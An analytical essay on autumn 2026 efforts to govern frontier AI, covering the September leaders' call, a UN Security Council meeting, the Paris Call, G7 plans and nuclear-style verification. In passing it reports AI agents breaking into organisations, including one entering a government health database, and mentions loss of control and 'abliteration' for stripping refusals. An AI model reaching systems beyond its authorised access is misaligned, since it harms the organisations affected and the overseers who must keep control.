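By September 2026 AI agents had broken into real organisations, and the dispute had become more urgent. On 21 September a group of national leaders published the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". They made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
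2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

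In the first request, the leaders called for mandatory testing but addressed companies, which cannot impose it on one another. Most of the signatories could propose a law requiring it at home, and those in the EU already have one. In the third request, the leaders committed only to exploring an institution, so a government could sign without deciding who would run it or whether its inspectors could enter a laboratory.

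The signatories listed by Finland's president are leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), writing a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries. The signatories include Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates, so the initiative was not only European. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign. France, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States did not, nor did China or India.

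Britain and Canada had their own plans. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement while Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told G7 counterparts on 22 September about an international "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had compared the board to the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis.

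The Financial Stability Board is only partly comparable to an international board for AI. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including American and Chinese ones. They agree on standards that are not legally binding, apply them at home and review one another's progress. National supervisors, rather than the board, examine individual banks. An AI board that tested models itself would need far more staff, and governments would have to give it access that no financial body has.

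### The Security Council on 23 September

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to hold a ministerial meeting on AI. It was the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The Council's earlier discussions of AI had mostly concerned war and disinformation. As late as December 2025, only four of its fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) backed a joint statement on AI and international security, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

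France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain. New evidence came on the day of the meeting, when Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, summarise the main positions. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write rules together within the UN and create a global governance mechanism. The British foreign secretary wanted governments to ensure that models are safe and companies transparent, and to prepare better for accidents. Fu called for cooperation that gave development and safety equal weight. Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. According to the Center on International Cooperation, he also warned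 that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Russia's deputy ambassador wanted humans to keep control of AI, but said that each state should set its own controls. He insisted that any dialogue be between governments and based on consensus. Russia, like the United States, therefore resisted a strong international authority.

The four invited experts were more willing than the largest powers to propose specific measures. Their proposals appear in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

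| Speaker | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN Scientific Panel | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reports, and secure channels for warnings about new threats |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Narrow agreements that every country can support, ways to verify commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control |
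| Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face | Mandatory sharing of "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, and more use of open-source tools |

Altman added that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can monitor them and keep them safe. Amodei's example of a narrow agreement was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The company heads all had something to gain. Common standards would also bind OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitors, and large companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. Hugging Face hosts open models, so Delangue benefits if governments see openness as a safety measure. He warned that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. These interests do not make the proposals wrong. Two leading American developers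 asked for international standards in the same room where their government argued against global governance.

### A channel between Washington and Beijing

President Trump had little interest in new controls that week. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) quotes his call to leave AI "exactly where it is". But on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington, the US and China said they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that they also scheduled a November dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. According to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026), the White House added that both leaders preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

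The channel could be very useful if, for example, an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company and officials in Beijing needed to learn quickly that it was not a deliberate attack. But the two governments published few details and did not commit to common tests or limits. Other countries also get no information from the arrangement unless one of the two governments chooses to share it.

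### The G7 ministers on 20 October

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October under a French chair. France issued a chair's statement on its own responsibility, which commits members to less than a joint declaration would. In it, France emphasised that the G7 could play a "unique role" in coordinating like-minded countries on the security of frontier models.

The boldest idea in the statement was a dedicated high-level group, but according to 春夏冬, this was only one of several ways to improve coordination that ministers had been "able to consider". The group would connect four existing G7 channels: the digital working group, the cybersecurity agencies, the cyber experts of finance ministries and central banks, and a cyber group under the foreign ministers. A frontier model that found a flaw in banking software could concern all four, and no single channel is currently in charge.

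The group would coordinate officials but not test models, so it would do much less than the board Canada had suggested a month earlier. Ministers preferred to use existing institutions. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, whose Hiroshima Process remains part of the foundation, whereas governments would compete over the design and leadership of a new institution. Using existing institutions probably also suits other governments that already run initiatives they want to keep.

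Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined the meeting for the discussion of children's safety online, but only G7 members and the OECD took part in the discussion of AI security. Kenya's president had signed the September call a month earlier.

### The Paris Call of 9 November

On 9 November President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and companies signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

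The signatories committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, publishing the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, and creating a public repository for those results. They accept that everyone involved in AI has responsibilities that depend on their role. They will also share information about serious incidents and early signs of harm.

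Some of the developers' promises go further than the Hiroshima Code. Companies commit to mechanisms that can shut down a model under their control, including during training and internal use, when the summer's accidents happened. They acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a published model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognise that the law should clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

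Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices", so a company that rarely allows outside evaluation could say it was complying. On incidents, the signatories see value in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. This adds little in the EU, where companies must obey the law anyway, and even less in countries whose authorities have set no standards.

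CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call "lacks teeth" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The criticism is fair, since the text has no common limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. The repository will be the easiest promise to check. If it is still empty in a year, the call will have achieved very little.

The list of signatories changed between versions. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society organisations, while the Dutch government's version a day later lists nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed. The word "verification" appears among the urgent priorities in the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security*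 (2026), but not in the Canadian version.

Only five countries signed both autumn texts: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The table shows what the G7 members and China had signed when the lists came out. Both texts remained open to new signatures.

| Government | September call | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Did not sign |
| France | Did not sign | Signed |
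| Japan | Did not sign | Signed |
| United Kingdom | Did not sign | Signed |
| Italy | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| EU | Commission president signed | Did not sign |
| China | Did not sign | Did not sign |

France, Japan and the United Kingdom may have been wary of the international institution that appears in the September text but not in the Paris one. That can't fully explain France's position, because its foreign minister asked for a global mechanism two days after the September call. France may have preferred a text of its own.

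Among the companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions without signing. The American government seems willing to discuss frontier risks as long as this does not lead to an authority over American companies.

### Back at the UN

António Guterres returned to the subject in the Security Council on 24 November. He asked states to agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said most states had had little say in technologies that would shape their futures, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carried the greatest responsibility.

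The Secretary-General can propose such a framework, but only states can create it. In September, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. But speakers do not negotiate in that debate, and the Assembly does not appear to have adopted a new decision on frontier AI since then.

### Three designs compared

These proposals amount to three designs: a UN-backed institution that sets standards and verifies compliance, a high-level G7 group, and a coalition of willing states and companies like the one in Paris.

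The UN has the best claim to legitimacy because every country could help shape the institution. The G7 has the weakest claim. Its Hiroshima Process has a Friends Group of 69 countries and the EU, but the group's members support a code that others wrote. The Paris coalition is open to any state and has attracted Bahrain and Sierra Leone, but the companies it is supposed to restrain helped to agree the text. Governments can reasonably consult developers about what is technically possible, but a developer should not be able to veto limits on its own product.

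The order is reversed when it comes to speed. The Paris Call came seven weeks after the September call, and the G7 took about five months to produce the Hiroshima Code in 2023. The UN took 17 months after the Global Digital Compact to appoint the members of its scientific panel. An institution with verification powers would probably need a treaty, which takes even longer. Signing quickly is a limited advantage, because the Paris signatories still have to build the framework they promised, and disagreements they avoided in November will come back when they have to choose a test.

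Expertise in frontier AI depends on access to the models as much as on knowledge. The Paris coalition includes several companies that build frontier models and governments that test them. The G7 can call on cybersecurity agencies and central banks, which know how an attack would spread through a power grid or a payment system. The UN could recruit good scientists, as it did for its panel, but would have to negotiate access to every model they wanted to examine. Any new institution would also compete for staff with companies that can pay much more.

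#### Hold over the United States and China

None of the designs deals well with the United States and China, and this matters most because those two countries have nearly all the leading developers. The General Assembly can create an institution against American wishes but cannot make American companies give it access. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any resolution. The G7 includes the United States, which can block consensus, but excludes China, and the Paris coalition includes neither government.

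The group does include some of the American developers, and its members have customers that developers want to reach. The September signatories include the European Commission, Australia, Canada and Singapore. If governments like these agreed that companies must pass the same tests before selling a model in their markets, a developer in California or Hangzhou would have a commercial reason to comply. Common tests would extend the EU's approach to more countries and let those countries help write the tests. They would work poorly against models whose weights anyone can download, and they would invite American retaliation. The US government has already threatened tariffs over European digital rules.

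The G20 is another possibility, and Britain wants to take international AI standards there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Its members include the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil and South Africa. But the G20 also works by consensus, so any text it adopts is likely to be a compromise that both the United States and China accept.

A narrow agreement on reporting incidents has the best chance of success. Bengio, Altman and Amodei all asked for better incident reporting, as did the leaders in September and the signatories in Paris, and the United States and China have agreed to a channel of their own. Governments give up much less control by reporting accidents than by accepting limits on what their companies may build, but reporting helps only after something has gone wrong.

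### The comparison with nuclear inspection

People who want verification often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that has inspected nuclear sites since the Cold War. In November, Guterres listed nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies people trust because governments hold their makers to account.

Nuclear inspectors rely largely on bookkeeping. A country declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. For each site they calculate

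missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg, ships 15 kg and has 103 kg at the end, 2 kg are missing. Inspectors then have to find out whether this is a measurement error or a theft. The IAEA uses 8 kg as the approximate amount needed for a first bomb, so inspectors know how precise their measurements have to be.

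The closest equivalent for AI is computing hardware. Advanced chips are physical objects from a small number of factories, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors could estimate the largest training run that a set of chips allows. For 3,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second and spend 40% of their time on useful work, 100 days of training gives

3,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

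which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, that is only 3% of the capacity. Counting the chips would therefore not be enough. Inspectors would also need trustworthy records of what each group of chips was doing, and those records would contain trade secrets.

The finished model is even harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so checking the stock would not reveal the theft as it could with plutonium. Inspectors also know what plutonium can do, whereas the tests for dangerous AI capabilities are still unreliable.

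The political difference between regulating nuclear weapons and regulating frontier AI is probably more important than the technical ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires most countries to give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Neither requirement applies to the five countries that already had the weapons, including the United States and China, though all five accept some inspections voluntarily. The United States and the Soviet Union supported the system partly because it restrained others more than themselves. A similar agency for frontier AI would have to inspect mainly American and Chinese companies, so the two most powerful states would bear most of the burden.

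Cold War arms control is a closer parallel for that problem. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases, because each wanted proof that the other was complying. The United States and China might accept similar inspections if both came to fear losing control of their models more than falling behind the other. Neither government's public statements suggest that it has reached that point.

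Inspection does not guarantee compliance either. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear accounts in 1992, but the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Agreements without inspection can do worse. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Without the verification he also asked for, Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons would add little to the existing ban.

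Aviation may be the most practical model among Guterres's examples. The UN's civil aviation agency sets minimum standards and audits national authorities, which certify the aircraft. Countries generally recognise one another's certificates but can keep out aircraft that fall below the standards. An AI agency on this pattern would not need its own laboratory for every test, and national officials could keep the most sensitive information to themselves. But it would need a competent regulator in each country with frontier developers, and the United States still relies on voluntary testing. Aviation authorities can also draw on decades of crash investigations, while the governments that met in Paris have not yet agreed how to classify an AI incident.
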